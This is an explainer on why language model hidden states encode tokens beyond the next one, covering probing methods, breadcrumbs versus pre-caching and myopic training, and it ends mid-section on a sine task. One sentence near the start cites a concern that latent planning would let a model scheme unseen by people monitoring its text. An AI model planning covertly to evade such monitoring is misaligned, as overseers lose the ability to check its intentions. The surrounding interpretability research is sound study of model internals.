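# Breadcrumbs or implicit planning: why language models represent tokens beyond the next one

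## What a language model's hidden state reveals about later tokens

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a short piece of text. Developers train it on that single task, using very large collections of text, and it writes by producing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. This procedure doesn't require the model to predict anything beyond the next token. Since 2023, however, researchers have shown in several models that the internal state at one point in a text carries information about words two, three or more steps ahead. This is called look-ahead. The term describes only what an observer can read out of the model, not why the information is there.

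Researchers disagree about why hidden states contain information about later words. One explanation is that the information is a by-product, because whatever helps a model with the next word tends to help with later words too. The other is that training pushes the model to prepare for later words, either by storing information it will need later or by choosing a later word and writing towards it. The question matters in practice because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people who monitor its text.

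### Tokens, layers and causal attention

Tokens are pieces of text, such as whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the study that first raised the question, uses the example "Madison Square Garden is located in". If each word counts as one token, GPT-J-6B, the open six-billion-parameter model used in the study, continues it with "New", then "York", then "City".

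GPT-J is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 28 layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. The hidden state $h_T^l$ is the vector at position $T$ after layer $l$. Many papers call it the residual stream, because it is a running sum of everything the layers have added. After the last layer, a decoder converts the hidden state into a probability for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. At the position of "in", the most probable token is "New".

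Each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately, and attention, which carries information between positions. At "in", for example, attention can add information from "Madison" or "Garden" to the vector. Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The state at "in" therefore cannot depend on the word the author wrote two positions later, and it would be exactly the same if the author had continued with "midtown Manhattan". Any information it holds about "York" comes from the six words of context and the model's parameters.

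Causal attention does let later positions read earlier states, though. Once the model has written "New" and must predict the next token, attention at that position can read the states at "in" and "Garden", so whatever the model computed there is still available.

### The loss and where its gradient goes

During training the text already exists, and the model predicts every token of it from the tokens before. The loss at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: 0.69 if "New" got a probability of 0.5, about 0.11 if it got 0.9. Training minimises the sum over all positions,

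$$\ell = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n ,$$

and each term scores one prediction, that of the very next token.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter changed a little, and training repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The same parameters are used at every position in the text. When the model predicts "York" after "in New", the loss at "New" depends on the hidden states that attention read, including the one at "in". The gradient of that loss therefore passes back through attention, and the resulting update changes what the model computes at "in". *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) starts from the observation that training tunes the weights for the present token and for later tokens at once. An objective made entirely of next-token predictions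 can thus still favor computation that helps predict later tokens, though this does not establish how much it does so in real language.

### Tools for reading a hidden state

A list of 4,096 numbers means nothing to a reader as it stands. Much research on the inside of language models assumes that properties of the text correspond to directions in the hidden state. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, define a feature in this way. Choose a vector $w$ and take its inner product with the hidden state, $\langle w, h\rangle$, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If the result is large wherever the text concerns New York and near zero elsewhere, $w$ is a New York feature. Researchers can also delete a feature. They subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along it,

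$$h \;\to\; h - \frac{\langle h, w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w ,$$

and watch what happens to the model's predictions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds these directions without labels. It is a second, small network that takes in a hidden state and computes a long list of activations, nearly all of them zero. It then multiplies each non-zero activation by that activation's own direction and adds the results. Researchers train it to make this sum as close as possible to the original hidden state while using few directions. This produces a large dictionary of candidate features, a handful of which are active on any given token. To guess what a feature represents, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is most active. Because the reconstruction is approximate, a dictionary can miss things that the model represents. Rofin and colleagues use SAEs from Gemma Scope, a published set for Google's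 Gemma 2 models.

Deleting a feature changes a whole distribution over tokens, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence reduces that change to one number. For the original distribution $P$ and the altered one $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

Suppose the model gives "York" a probability of 0.9 and "Jersey" 0.1 after "New", and deleting a feature at "in" shifts both to 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the deletion changes nothing. Because it weights each token by its original probability, it is most sensitive to drops in the probability of tokens that were likely before the deletion.

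The probe is the oldest of these tools. A linear probe maps a hidden state $h$ to probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. Researchers collect many hidden states, each paired with the answer the probe should predict, which in research on look-ahead is a later token. They keep the language model frozen, fit $W$ and $b$ to part of the data, and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.

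### Future Lens

Pal and colleagues asked how well one can recover text beyond the next token from a single hidden state. They numbered the target tokens by distance, so from the state at "in", $N=0$ is the next token, "New", $N=1$ is "York", and $N=2$ is "City". The experiments stop at $N=3$. A decoder's prediction counts as correct if it matches the token that GPT-J later ranks first.

Their first method is linear and has two versions. In the first, a matrix maps the hidden state at "in" directly to scores over the vocabulary. In the second, a matrix maps it to an estimate of the last-layer hidden state one or more positions later, which GPT-J's decoder turns into a token. A perfect matrix of this second type would map the state at "in" to the state from which GPT-J predicts "York". The look-ahead map that Rofin and colleagues train is a close variant. Pal and colleagues fitted a separate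 matrix for each layer and each distance, using 100,000 token positions from the Pile, the text collection on which GPT-J was trained.

The second method is a causal intervention. It runs GPT-J on an unrelated stock phrase, such as a polite request to hear more about something, and replaces the hidden state of the phrase's last token with the state from "in" at the same layer. The remaining layers then run as usual. The stock phrase is unlikely to lead to "New York City" by itself, so if those words appear, the information came from the transplanted state. The experiment used four such phrases.

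A transplant may fail because the information is absent or because the phrase does not bring it out. The third method addresses the second possibility by learning the phrase. Pal and colleagues replaced the real words with ten trainable vectors in front of the transplanted state, using a separate set for each layer. They adjusted these vectors by gradient descent until GPT-J's output came close, in KL divergence, to its output in the original context, and left GPT-J's own weights unchanged.

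In both prompt methods, the experimenters append the true "New" after the transplanted state to test for "York", and "New York" to test for "City". The scores of the prompt methods therefore reflect extra information that the linear methods don't have. The table gives accuracy at $N=1$ from layer 14, separately for positions where the last context token is short (under four characters) and long.

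| Method | What the authors trained | What it reads besides the hidden state | Short last token | Long last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to the vocabulary | a matrix of 4,096 by 50,400 | nothing | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| Linear, to a later hidden state | a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 | nothing | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Fixed prompt | nothing | a stock phrase and the tokens before the target | 21.8% | 18.0% |
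| Learned prompt | ten vectors per layer | those vectors and the tokens before the target | 46.9% | 52.1% |

The study's headline accuracy, more than 48%, comes from the learned prompt. This is more than double the 20.1% at $N=1$ for a baseline that predicts from a table of word pairs, which Pal and colleagues counted in 900,000 documents of the Pile. However, the learned-prompt method has two advantages: it is given "New" before it has to produce "York", and it uses half of GPT-J, from layer 14 onwards. Some of its success may therefore come from GPT-J working out the continuation afresh from a good hint. That cannot explain all of it, because the fixed prompts had the same two advantages and did worst of all. Testing the learned prompt with an unrelated hidden state inserted would show how much the right state contributes. The linear models, which use one hidden state and nothing else,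 reach about 25% accuracy, a few points above the word-pair table.

Accuracy also depends on the layer. For the next token, it peaks at the last layer, because the decoder reads from there. For the token after it, the learned prompt is most accurate at the middle layers, peaking at layer 14 of 28. The upper layers appear to lose some of the information about "York", or at least make it harder to extract, as they form the prediction of "New".

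The learned prompt's accuracy changed little with distance and was still 46.9% at $N=3$. But by then the model has read three true tokens after the transplant, so the flat curve does not prove that a single state encodes the fourth token as strongly as the second. Prompts optimised for $N=1$ also worked well at the other distances, while prompts optimised for those distances did poorly at $N=1$.

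Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so their sample of 1,000 leans towards easy cases. Within that sample, look-ahead was strongest where the text was most predictable. The learned prompt found the token after next 26% of the time when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30%, 57% when it was 30 to 60%, 77% when it was 60 to 90%, and 95% when it was above 90%.

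Multi-token named entities, which a model could complete once it has recognised them, were predicted no more accurately than other tokens (44%, 42% and 37% at the three distances). This suggests that the successes are not mostly long names. The learned prompt's advantage over the linear methods depends on the type of token. It is largest after ordinary lower-case words (51.9% against 26.4% for the better linear version), and it reverses after capitalised fragments with no space before them, though these make up only about 24 of the 1,000 test cases.

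The study covers one model, mostly English text and four tokens. Later work makes look-ahead seem less like a fixed property of transformers. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the linear method just before the English article "a" or "an", where the right choice depends on the sound of the following word. In late layers, the word after the article was among the probe's top five guesses around 90% of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen tokens in matched contexts. Representing a word like "accountant" before the article would help even a model trained only to choose between "a" and "an".

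How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the kind of text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the computation a model does before its output into a short code, then measured how much information that code shares with each later token. The shared information fell steadily after the first few tokens on strings from an artificial grammar, where local rules govern what can follow, but stayed comparatively high for more distant tokens on path-finding problems.

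Training also affects how much a hidden state reveals about later tokens. *LightMTP* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once, using linear probes on the last hidden state for every distance from 1 to 20. The multi-token models generally showed more look-ahead, though one of them fell below the ordinary model from the twelfth token on. They were also often worse at predicting the next token. If this is because the hidden state has limited room, ordinary training should favor storing information for later tokens only when it improves their prediction more than it harms prediction of the next one.

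### Reading later tokens where there is no plan

A probe can predict a later token from a model's hidden state even if the model has not planned that token. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. After "6", its hidden state must represent the 6, since otherwise the model could not produce 8. A probe for the token two places on only needs to learn that 6 goes with 10, 4 with 8, and so on, and a probe for the token three places on needs to learn that 6 goes with 12. Both probes will always be right, although the model has computed only what it needs for 8 and nothing about 10 or 12. The rule that gives the later tokens is in each probe's matrix. Similarly, if a model always outputs the same token, a probe can predict its output a thousand steps ahead without using the hidden state.

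The same happens with fixed phrases in ordinary language. When GPT-J reads "Marty McFly from", Pal and colleagues' learned prompt decodes "Back to the Future" from the hidden state at "from" in layer 25. To predict "Back", the model must have recognised the film, which is enough to supply the other three words. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after the fragments "The", "E" and "iff", before reading the rest of the name. Similarly, in "New York City", a feature for New York helps predict "New" and remains useful for predicting "York" and "City".

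Baselines rule out some of these trivial explanations. The weakest is a word-frequency (unigram) baseline, which ignores the context and always guesses the most common tokens. A probe that does no better has learned only that tokens such as commas and "the" are common, and nothing from the hidden state. On ordinary text, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that linear probes drop to this baseline about eight tokens ahead.

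A bigram baseline is harder to beat because it uses one token of context. Beating it would rule out the possibility that the probe only recovers a token's identity from the hidden state and predicts what usually follows that token. Pal and colleagues do not specify which token the bigram table starts from, which affects exactly what the baseline rules out. A table that starts from "in" and guesses two places ahead is a fair comparison for the linear methods, which use only the hidden state at "in", while one that starts from "New" is a fair comparison for the prompt methods, which also use "New".

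Neither baseline accounts for the even numbers or the film title. "Back to the Future" depends on "Marty McFly", which no table of adjacent words connects with "Future", so a probe that decodes the title beats the bigram table. But the probe does this using a feature that the model needed for the next token. Beating such a baseline shows that the hidden state contains information the baseline lacks, but not why the information is there.

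### When the probe does the work

The even-number case also shows that a probe may do some of the computation itself. All the information in a hidden state comes from the text the model has read. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can therefore recover any property computable from the input, so an experimenter learns nothing from accuracy alone. Imagine a probe as large as GPT-J, attached to a hidden state that still encodes the six words of the prompt. The probe could reconstruct "Madison Square Garden is located in", run its own language model on those words and output "York" with great accuracy, doing all of the predicting itself.

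Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word an arbitrary label, so that there is no regularity left for the language model to have represented, and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Any success on this control task is the probe's own memorising. The selectivity of the probe is the difference,

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task},$$

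and only a probe with high selectivity supports conclusions about the model. The correction can overturn a comparison. On the task of naming parts of speech, one layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same probe accuracy as a random representation, which suggests that the layer had nothing to offer. Its selectivity was much higher.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this literature and reports that linear probes tend to be selective while non-linear ones do not, which is the main reason research on look-ahead relies on linear probes. But even a linear probe can be large enough to learn word associations. For example, the matrix that Pal and colleagues fit from hidden state to vocabulary has more than 200 million entries. Linear probes can also miss information that is in the hidden state in non-linear form. This may explain the gap between the linear methods and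 the learned prompt in *Future Lens*. Pal and colleagues suggest that the state contains the information needed to complete a long word, but that GPT-J's own later layers are needed to extract it.

Even a selective probe shows only what a hidden state contains, and a model may never use some of that information. Hanna and Ameisen tested this directly. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. They trained a small non-linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. The probe worked well on Llama-3 8B, with F1 scores (a measure that combines hits and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly all layers. Scores for two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, came close to 0.6.

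Hanna and Ameisen then took two prompts that led to different animals. While the model continued the first, they replaced all its activations at the last prompt token, in every layer, with those from the second. If the choice of animal was stored at that position, the second animal should now appear. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tried (the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was not among them), and in most cases the original animal stayed. They acknowledge that the model might spread the choice over several places, in which case a swap at a single position would be too weak. But the generated sentences also give little sign that the model was preparing for a particular animal. For example, one describes a "small, curious fox" darting into a garage, and those adjectives fit many other animals.

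A probe can therefore succeed for at least three reasons, which *Before the Choice* (2026) distinguishes in discussing how models represent possible future states. The model may encode relations in its subject matter from which the future follows, it may have worked out the consequences as it read, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct them. All three can occur in one experiment. Controls on the probe address the third, but distinguishing the first two requires evidence about the model's training or about the effect of changing its internal states.

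Another example from Hanna and Ameisen illustrates the difference. A model given "The capital of Texas" will continue with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and if so, deleting that representation can stop it from writing "Austin" later. Unlike the New York feature at "in", this representation doesn't help predict the next token, because "is" follows whatever the capital is. Probes at "Texas" and "in" would both find the name of an upcoming city, but their accuracy wouldn't show whether that information is there because what helps predict the next token also helps predict later ones, or because the model computes it in preparation for them.

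## Two explanations of look-ahead: breadcrumbs and pre-caching

Wu and colleagues named these two possibilities. Under pre-caching, a model computes and stores features at one position because they will be useful at later ones, even if they are irrelevant to the current prediction. Under breadcrumbs, the features that most help the current prediction are also the most useful later, so the model leaves usable information behind as a by-product. The representation of Austin at "Texas" would be pre-caching, and the New York feature at "in" would be a breadcrumb.

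Their definitions put "deliberately" and "unintentionally" in quotation marks because nobody can inspect a network's intentions. Researchers can trace where the training signal comes from, though. Pre-caching requires a signal from the loss at later positions to the computation at earlier ones, while breadcrumbs would appear even without that signal.

### The training signal as a triangular table

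To separate the effects of different positions, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the shared parameters $\theta$, and then give all the copies the same values. Because attention is causal, the loss at position $j$ depends only on the copies at positions 1 to $j$, and the gradient of the total loss splits into

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j .$$

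The entry $(i,j)$ measures how a small change in the computation at position $i$ affects the loss at position $j$. For example, a model given the tokens "in", "New" and "York" must predict "New", "York" and "City" in turn.

| | Loss on "New" | Loss on "York" | Loss on "City" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at "in" | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ |
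| Computation at "New" | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ |
| Computation at "York" | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3$ |

The zeros are there because a later computation can't affect an earlier prediction. The diagonal entries favor computation that helps a position's own prediction, and the entries above the diagonal favor computation that helps later ones. Training adds all six into a single update. With 64 tokens, the length Wu and colleagues used, there are 64 diagonal entries and 2,016 above the diagonal. Many of those 2,016 may be close to zero, so we can't tell from the count which group matters more.

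Suppose strengthening a feature at "in" by one unit raises the loss on "New" by 0.1, because it crowds out something useful there, lowers the loss on "York" by 0.3 and leaves "City" unchanged. The first row adds up to −0.2, so ordinary training strengthens the feature and the model gets slightly worse at predicting "New". Training on the diagonal entry alone would have weakened the feature, so it is pre-cached. If the feature had also lowered the loss on "New", training on the diagonal entry would have been enough to produce it, and the feature would be a breadcrumb.

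Every entry above the diagonal passes through attention. For the entry linking "in" to "City", attention at "York" can read the state at "in" directly, or it can read the state at "New" after attention there has read "in". Wu and colleagues count the weights a position uses to read earlier states as part of that position's own computation. Learning to read from "in" therefore belongs to the diagonal, and learning to write something at "in" for later positions to read belongs above it. This is why a model trained on the diagonal entries alone can still use context.

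They also built a task in which the diagonal gives no reason to compute the useful feature. At each position the model reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch. The answer is $x_n$ if the switch is off and $\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10})$ if it is on. The answer at position $n$ never uses $\sin(10x_n)$, but any of the next ten answers can. A two-layer model that doesn't compute the sines in advance must compute ten at once in its last layer, while one that computes each sine as the number arrives only has to add them up. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first-layer state at position $n$. The model learned to compute it early even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never used in an answer.

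### Induction heads: pre-caching without look-ahead

In the sine task, the stored value also gives some information about later answers, since it is one of the ten terms summed to produce each of them. Other pre-cached features do not predict any later token. The standard example is the feature that an induction head relies on.

Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out attention separately. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. If a random text contains "K 7" and later another "K", the head raises the probability of "7".

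This takes two heads in different layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the "7" and the second "K" at first share no information that attention could use to match them. A head in the earlier layer therefore attends from every position to the one before and copies that token's identity, so the state at "7" also records that the previous token was "K". According to *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023), the copying step turns the vector for "K" into a different direction, which lets the state at "7" hold both "this token is 7" and "the previous token was K" without mixing them up. At the second "K", the induction head attends to the position whose previous token was "K" and copies the "7" there to the output.

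Bietti and colleagues trained small models on artificial text in which a few characters each had a fixed successor within a sequence, but the successors changed from one sequence to the next. When those few characters were the same in every sequence, a two-layer model predicted each successor with over 99% accuracy after its first appearance. A one-layer model reached around 55%.

When the model reads the first "7", the feature "the previous token was K" doesn't help it predict the next token, because the text is random. The feature helps only at the second "K", through an entry above the diagonal. It carries no information about whether or when "K" will return, so a probe for the token two or ten places later would gain nothing from it. A search for pre-caching only among features that predict later tokens would therefore miss this one.

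In ordinary text, knowing the previous token also helps with the next prediction. For example, "York" is more likely to precede "City" when it follows "New" than when it follows "in". Rofin and colleagues built a task that removes this benefit. The model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then has to produce the tokens that most often followed "A" among those ten. Because the first half is random, the feature "the preceding token is A" can't improve any prediction there. Normally trained two-layer models got the first token of the second half right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for models trained without the entries above the diagonal. However, Rofin and colleagues suspect that the normal models found a shortcut instead of the full two-layer circuit. They saw a clear contribution from later losses only when they gave the two halves separate parameters.

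The induction circuit also raises the question of how pre-caching gets started. An entry above the diagonal is zero unless some later computation already responds to the feature, which can't happen before the feature exists. The training runs of Bietti and colleagues suggest an answer. At the start, attention is spread almost evenly, so every position receives an average of the tokens before it, including a faint trace of the previous one. Their model first learned what to output from this average, and only then where to attend. The trace was presumably enough for the later layer to start using it, after which the gradient could train the earlier layer to sharpen it.

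### A topic feature helps now and later

For example, a feature that is active throughout a recipe and makes words such as "flour" and "oven" more likely is a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition. It helps the next prediction wherever it appears, so the diagonal entries favor it, and it is also informative about the rest of the text.

However, later positions can read the feature through attention, so the entries above the diagonal also reinforce it. Suppose that strengthening the feature at one position lowers the loss there by 0.05 and the loss at each of the next thirty positions by 0.01. Later positions account for 0.30 of the total benefit of 0.35. The feature is still a breadcrumb, because the 0.05 reduction at its own position would have been enough for training to develop it.

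Rofin and colleagues would classify the recipe feature differently. They call the part of the gradient that reaches a hidden state from the next token's loss "direct learning", and the part that reaches it from later losses "pre-caching", whether or not the feature also helps the next prediction. (A third part, "circuit sharing", comes from losses that affect the same parameters without passing through that hidden state.) They then ask which part contributed most to the feature. For the recipe feature, pre-caching would have contributed more than direct learning. A "pre-cached feature" can therefore mean one that needs later losses to exist, or one to which later losses contributed more than the next token's loss did.

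### Two histories with the same next-token odds

A model may also have to distinguish two histories that make no difference to the next token but do affect the ones after it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a process that gives an exact example. It repeats three steps forever: it emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can assign a probability to each of the three steps being due next. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is the reader's belief state. After a token $x$ it becomes

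$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} ,$$

where the matrix entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The reader starts by giving each step of the cycle a probability of one third. After "01", the reader knows that the coin flip is next, because no other part of the cycle can produce a 0 followed by a 1. After "10", it is equally likely that the 0 was the coin flip or that the 1 was the coin flip and the 0 was the fixed one after it.

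| Tokens so far | Belief (0 due, 1 due, flip due) | Next token is 0 | Token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A feature that tells these two histories apart can't improve the prediction of the third token. But if the third token is 0 in both cases, the fourth must be 0 after "010" and 1 after "100". A model that had lost the distinction could do no better than give each option a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, while a perfect predictor would have zero loss.

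Next-token training therefore favors preserving the distinction, though a transformer doesn't have to compute it early. At the third position, it can attend to the first two tokens again and compute the answer then. A recurrent network can't look back this way because it only passes a single state forward. Shai and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a recurrent network which predicts as well as possible must keep all the information that bears on any part of the future. They only hypothesize that this holds for transformers. As in the sine task, whether a transformer pre-caches probably depends on whether computing something early saves computation later.

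Shai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on small transformers. One test used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token odds. A linear regression recovered these belief states from the model's hidden states, but only when it used all layers together. The distances between belief states in the model's representation matched the true distances closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-token odds much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). Shai and colleagues point out that, before the output, a model can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token. This is consistent with the finding in *Future Lens* that look-ahead peaks in the middle layers.

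These transformers kept information that had no immediate use. The regression doesn't show which entries of the gradient table were responsible, because the model might have learned the same distinction at positions where that distinction does affect the next token. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the model uses the representation to update its predictions.

The same process also shows that information can matter for the future without predicting any single later token. Suppose the reader knows the position in the cycle and has seen the first random bit. Every later token is still 50/50, including the third bit, which depends on a second bit that hasn't arrived, so probes for individual later tokens would do no better than chance. But the model still needs the first bit to predict the third once the second arrives.

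### Why a feature exists, what it encodes and what it causes

Research on look-ahead often conflates three questions about a feature: why training produced it, what it encodes, and what it causes when the model runs. Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are answers to the first question, and look-ahead concerns the second. Implicit planning is a claim about the third, since it requires a representation of a later token to cause that token and influence the words before it.

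| Feature | Losses that favor it | Later tokens it predicts | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe topic | next and later | "flour", "oven" | makes recipe words more likely |
| "The previous token was K", in random text | later only | none | lets the model copy "7" after the next "K" |
| "01" rather than "10" | later only | the token after next | untested |
| Austin, at "Texas" | later only | "Austin" | makes "Austin" more likely two tokens on |

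Even the Austin feature isn't planning in the full sense, because it doesn't influence the choice of "is".

Planning doesn't require pre-caching either. When a model uses "accountant" to choose "an", a later word shapes an earlier one. The diagonal entries are enough to produce the representation of "accountant", because it helps the model predict the article. Evidence against pre-caching is therefore not necessarily evidence against planning.

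Both main studies of pre-caching measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another. Wu and colleagues found that losses on later tokens matter more in larger models, and suggest that these models are "planning for the future" in a way that small ones can't. But their measurements concern why features arise, and the sine model would pass the same test without choosing any later output. Rofin and colleagues found that features with a larger effect on later predictions contribute less to look-ahead. They conclude that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning, which they don't define. But their result relates the effects of features to what the features encode, and none of the features in the experiment had been shown to represent a later word the model had chosen.

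### Two statements of the breadcrumbs hypothesis

The breadcrumbs hypothesis has two versions. Wu and colleagues state it formally as the claim that the myopia gap is small, meaning that a model trained without the entries above the diagonal can reach almost the same loss as one trained normally. They treat this as a property of the architecture and the data together, and note that little can be inferred from it about any particular trained model. Rofin and colleagues' version is about the cause of look-ahead, which they say arises because predictions at different positions need similar features.

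A model can do a great deal of pre-caching even if the gap is small. Suppose that preparing for later tokens raises the loss by 0.30 at the positions that do the preparing and lowers it by 0.32 at the positions that benefit. Without any preparation, the total loss would rise by only 0.02, even though the model devotes considerable capacity to it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they also estimate how much pre-caching worsens a normally trained model's current predictions.

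The gap can also be large when look-ahead comes entirely from shared features, because induction heads and similar circuits lower the loss at later positions without making any later token predictable in advance. An experiment by Rofin and colleagues on simple children's stories gives some evidence for this. Small models trained without the entries above the diagonal ended with a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal models. Yet probes for twenty grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, did about equally well on both. In the normal models, the next token's loss contributed more to these features than later losses did. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the story, to which later losses contributed more in the middle layers. Rofin and colleagues didn't measure look-ahead in these models, so the source of any look-ahead there is unknown.

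## Training without any incentive to prepare for later tokens

Pre-caching depends on a signal from later losses to earlier computation, so researchers can test for it by removing that signal and measuring how much worse the model gets. Wu and colleagues call training without this signal myopic training. It updates the weights using only the diagonal entries of the gradient table.

### Stopping the gradient inside attention

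Every path from one position to a later loss runs through attention, so myopic training blocks the gradient there. When position $i$ reads position $j$, attention multiplies the hidden state $h_j$ by two weight matrices. One gives a key, $k_j = W_K h_j$, which affects how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. The other gives a value, $v_j = W_V h_j$, which is the information that position $i$ receives. The output is a weighted average of the values,

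$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j\le i} \exp(q_i\cdot k_j)\, v_j ,$$

where the query $q_i$ comes from the hidden state at position $i$ itself and $Z_i$ makes the weights add up to 1.

In myopic training, the keys and values of earlier positions come from a detached copy of their hidden states. The copy contains the same numbers, but the gradient calculation treats them as constants. For any set of weights, the model therefore makes the same predictions as in ordinary training, and only the weight update differs. After "in New", the loss on "York" still adjusts $W_K$ and $W_V$, so the model learns what to look for at "in" and how to use it. But this loss can't adjust the computation that produced the state at "in".

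Wu and colleagues also define what such training should arrive at. The weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta) .$$

The last argument is the copy of the weights used at position $i$, where the model makes the prediction, and the other arguments are the copies that produced the earlier states. With those earlier states held fixed, no other weights would predict the next token better on average. Ordinary training instead minimises the loss over all the copies together, so it also adjusts the earlier copies to improve later predictions.

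They prove that myopic training converges to such a solution if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and depends more on the weights at the current position than on those at earlier ones. The loss of a real transformer isn't convex, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it works in practice.

### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

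The myopia gap is the lowest total loss that a myopic model can reach minus the lowest that any model with the same architecture can reach. In practice, Wu and colleagues estimate it by training one model myopically and one normally, then subtracting the normal model's loss from the myopic model's.

Take a model with two positions, where the first has room for only one feature.

| Feature stored at position 1 | Reduction in loss at position 1 | Reduction in loss at position 2 | Total |
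|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Normal training picks B because B reduces the total loss more. Myopic training uses only the first column, so it picks A. The myopic model's total loss is therefore higher by 0.2, which is the gap. If A also reduced the later loss by 0.8, both methods would pick A and the gap would be zero. A would then be a breadcrumb, as useful at the later position as anything the model could have prepared for it.

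The gap of 0.2 is the difference between two larger numbers. The myopic model does 0.5 better at position 1, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia bonus, and 0.7 worse at position 2, the myopia malus. A gap near zero could therefore conceal a large bonus and an equally large malus. Calculating the bonus exactly would take a separate optimisation for every position, so they use a cheaper measure, the local myopia bonus:

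$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( \ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta) \big) .$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the weights of a normally trained model. Wu and colleagues freeze that model and train a second one, which reads the frozen model's hidden states at all earlier positions and only has to predict the next token. The local bonus is how much better the second model does. In the example, the second model would gain 0.5 by storing A at position 1 and lose nothing at position 2, because it would still read B from the frozen model. The local bonus is therefore 0.5, which better indicates what the normal model loses to prepare for later tokens than the gap does.

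### The sine task

Wu and colleagues' sine task is a good check on the method because storing the sines helps only with later answers. They expected a model with the same number of parameters that doesn't pre-cache to be much less accurate, because it would have to compute a nonlinear function of ten numbers in a single layer.

Linear probes on the normally trained models show the layer at which each sine appears. At position $n$, the input to the first layer contains only $x_n$, and the first layer adds $\sin(10x_n)$ but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, the state contains the ten earlier sines, all along a single direction, as they would be if the model had stored only their sum. The probes can't have computed the sines themselves, because a linear probe can't compute a sine from $x_n$ when the correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ is below $10^{-20}$.

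The losses differ greatly. Wu and colleagues used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They divided it by $p$, the probability that the switch is on, because the sines matter only then. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

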